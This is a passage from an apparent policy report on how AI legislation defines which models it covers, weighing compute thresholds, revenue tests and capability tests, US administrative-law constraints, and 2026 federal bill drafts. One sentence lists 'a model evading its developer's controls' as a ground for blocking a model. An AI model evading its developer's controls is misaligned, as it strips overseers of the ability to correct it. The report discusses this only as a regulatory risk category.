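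No federal statute currently defines a frontier model, so the third row is hypothetical. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that an American agency would be slow because it normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments, answer them, publish a final rule and wait another 30 to 60 days. If the rule is economically significant, a White House office also reviews it, which typically adds several months. If training efficiency triples every year, a threshold that was right when the agency began would be nine times too high after two years.

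An agency can speed up a rule by skipping steps for "good cause", as Commerce did in October 2023 when it waived the 30-day wait for a rule on chip sales to China. Congress can also shorten the comment period or set a deadline for the final rule. The exemption for military and foreign affairs, which made the 1999 change quick, would be harder to claim for a rule on how American companies test their own models.

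Courts can then strike down the rule. Until 2024, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide which reading is best. *Legal Considerations* illustrates the difference with a 2011 case about electric motors. Congress had told the Department of Energy to regulate "small electric motors", and the department included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers argued that anything above 1 horsepower was not small. The department won because its reading was reasonable, but today a court could prefer the manufacturers' reading. A court could likewise reject an agency's reading of which models count as "frontier".

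Congress can avoid this by expressly authorising an agency to define the term. But if the statute lets the agency set only the number of operations, the agency would be stuck with that unit, much as Commerce was with MTOPS, and couldn't switch to a test of capabilities when compute stops being informative.

Giving an agency very broad authority carries legal risks. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first invoked by name in 2022, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. Suppose Congress let Commerce set the "technical conditions" for licensing frontier models, and ten years later Commerce added a capability test to catch a new type of system that needs little compute. A sceptical court might hold that Congress had never clearly approved the extension. The nondelegation doctrine forbids Congress to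 hand over its legislative power, even explicitly. The Supreme Court has used it to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935, but some lawyers expect the Court to revive it.

These rulings concern federal agencies and do not bind the Commission. They suggest that a federal bill should list the kinds of measure an agency may use, including capabilities, and state the definition's purpose. The agency could then better defend itself in court if it changed more than the number.

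### Alternatives to a fixed compute threshold

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed federal rules for developers of models requiring more than 10^25 operations that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. The proposal would cover far more of the leading models than the state laws do. It would probably cover many of Anthropic's own 2026 models, most of which used fewer than 10^26 operations.

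The spending test would also cover laboratories with rich investors but little revenue, which escape the heavier duties in those laws.

But if efficiency triples each year, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations compensates for only about two years of progress. The proposal also defines "covered developer" but not "covered model", a term it uses throughout, so it is unclear whether a small model that a covered developer distilled with 10^24 operations would be included. Because the proposal keeps most of SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, it would probably not have made the Hugging Face hack reportable.

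A law could tie its threshold to the frontier by covering every model trained with, say, at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known training run. If Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 3's training compute is right, that model would have put the threshold at 4.6×10^25 FLOP. The threshold would rise as training runs grew, without any amendment to the law, and older models would fall below it.

Developers would need to know how much compute their rivals had used, which is usually secret. A regulator could collect the totals in confidence and publish one figure a year, but a single company could still raise it. Training a model with 5×10^27 operations would raise the threshold to 5×10^26 and exempt Grok 3, though Grok 3 would be no safer than before. The rule suits a legislature that wants to oversee the leading developers, but not one concerned with a fixed level of danger.

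*Legal Considerations* describes another way to keep the definition current, based on what regulators already understand. American law restricts the manufacture of any "new" chemical, meaning one that is not on a list kept by the Environmental Protection Agency. Similarly, a model could count as frontier until a regulator knew its type well enough. This comes close to the ordinary meaning of "frontier", but someone would have to judge how unfamiliar each model was, and there is no obvious way to measure that before testing.

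Tests based on cost or revenue are easy to check against company accounts and show who can afford to comply, but they are poor evidence of danger. A company with $400 million in AI revenue and a research budget of $900 million would fall outside Anthropic's proposal. A fifth of that budget would pay for a training run of about 2.6×10^26 operations at Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million per 10^26.

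A law can use one large model to identify a company and then regulate everything the company builds, as the July 2025 version of SB 53 would have done. Such a law covers smaller and distilled models without a separate calculation for each. It also gives a company less reason to keep one model just below the threshold. However, the law still needs a test for which companies to include, and that test would exclude a small laboratory with an unusually efficient method, even if its model were the most dangerous in the world.

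**Capability tests.** A May 2024 version of SB 1047 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. The second condition would have caught efficient models that the first missed. Legislators later replaced it with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. *Legal Considerations* points out that the second condition then narrowed the definition instead of widening it, because a model had to meet only one of the two conditions in May but both in the final version.

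The May wording would have been hard to apply, because there was probably no 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations to compare with. As small models improve, a fixed standard of ability also covers more and more of them, including many that turn out to be harmless.

The more basic problem is that a capability test comes too late for duties that apply during training. Good benchmarks for general abilities are also hard to design. Anthropic suggests adding a capability threshold "over time" but doesn't specify one. Compute could trigger the duties that apply during training, and capability could trigger later ones. The AI Act partly works this way, but it would need a duty to notify the Commission of models that match the best models with less compute.

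### How the 2026 bills define coverage

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). The draft uses the same 10^26 threshold as the state laws.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. These figures attracted attention, but they do not define which models the bill covers. SB 53 uses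 similar figures to define a catastrophic risk.

An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represents the proposals in the June framework. If that includes the framework's scope, the bill would cover developers above 10^25 operations that also meet one of the financial tests. But the framework lists automated research and development among its main risks, and the draft bill does not include it among its three grounds for blocking a model.

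Critics objected mainly to the limits the bill would put on government power. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, another bill by Obernolte and Trahan, and argued that it might make it harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic soon promised to rewrite part of the bill.

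The draft would also override some state laws. At present, a state can try another threshold if Congress or a neighbouring state chooses a poor one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the states as laboratories for this reason, though it finds that only the more modest experiments have become law. If one federal definition replaced all the state ones and then went out of date, no state could cover the models it missed. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported that in June Anthropic had urged Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal one.

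### Do compute thresholds protect small developers?

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends compute thresholds partly because they spare small companies. But the Center for Data Innovation argued in August 2026 that a fixed threshold would eventually burden developers of harmless models.

Both can be right at different times. If the price of computing halves every two years, the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for 10^26 operations in 2024 falls to $35 million in 2026 and about $9 million in 2030, which many start-ups could afford. A threshold of 10^25 would protect even fewer of them, since a training run of that size would cost about $3.5 million in 2026. Cheaper computing also brought the Power Mac under the definition of a "high performance computer" in 1999.

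The financial tests in Anthropic's proposal matter more to small companies than its compute threshold does. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the combined test would probably cover only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta. The state laws similarly rely on revenue, but California's November recommendations call for baseline standards for "all AI companies".

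A revenue test exempts a small company whether or not its model is safe. Legislators who want to spare start-ups could instead scale the duties to company size, for example by requiring a short notification from every developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold and an independent audit only from large companies.

### What would settle the argument over compute?

In a July 2024 essay, Sara Hooker concluded that compute thresholds, as governments had designed them, were shortsighted and likely to fail. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can predict well which abilities appear at which scale. She recommended thresholds that change as the field develops, combined with other measures of risk. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds, but only as a first filter.

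Supporters and critics of MTOPS had much the same argument. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that some supporters considered an imperfect benchmark better than none. A commission at the Center for Strategic and International Studies concluded in 2001 that no single measure, including MTOPS, was adequate, and wanted to abolish the controls. The government kept a threshold but changed the unit, without showing that either side was wrong.

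To answer Hooker, researchers would have to test many models for a particular danger and show that it appears at around the same amount of compute, even as architectures and training methods change. No government has published such evidence for the thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Finding a few dangerous models above a threshold would not be enough, since Hooker does not deny that large models can be dangerous.

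Heim and Koessler accept that a compute threshold will catch some harmless models, because the next stage of assessment can clear them. Their position would be weaker if serious new abilities regularly appeared first in models below the threshold, or if someone found a better measure that was also available before training. Anthropic's statement that some models below 10^26 had advanced the frontier suggests that this figure may be too high. It is less of an argument against using compute as a filter, because a threshold of 10^25 might have caught those models.

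Current laws will not produce much of the evidence needed to settle this, because they require risk assessments mainly for models above the threshold. Governments could collect it by testing a sample of the strongest models below each threshold every year, including open-weight models, which they can download without the developer's permission. If those models repeatedly matched the ones above the threshold on dangerous tasks, regulators would have a reason to lower the threshold or stop relying on compute.
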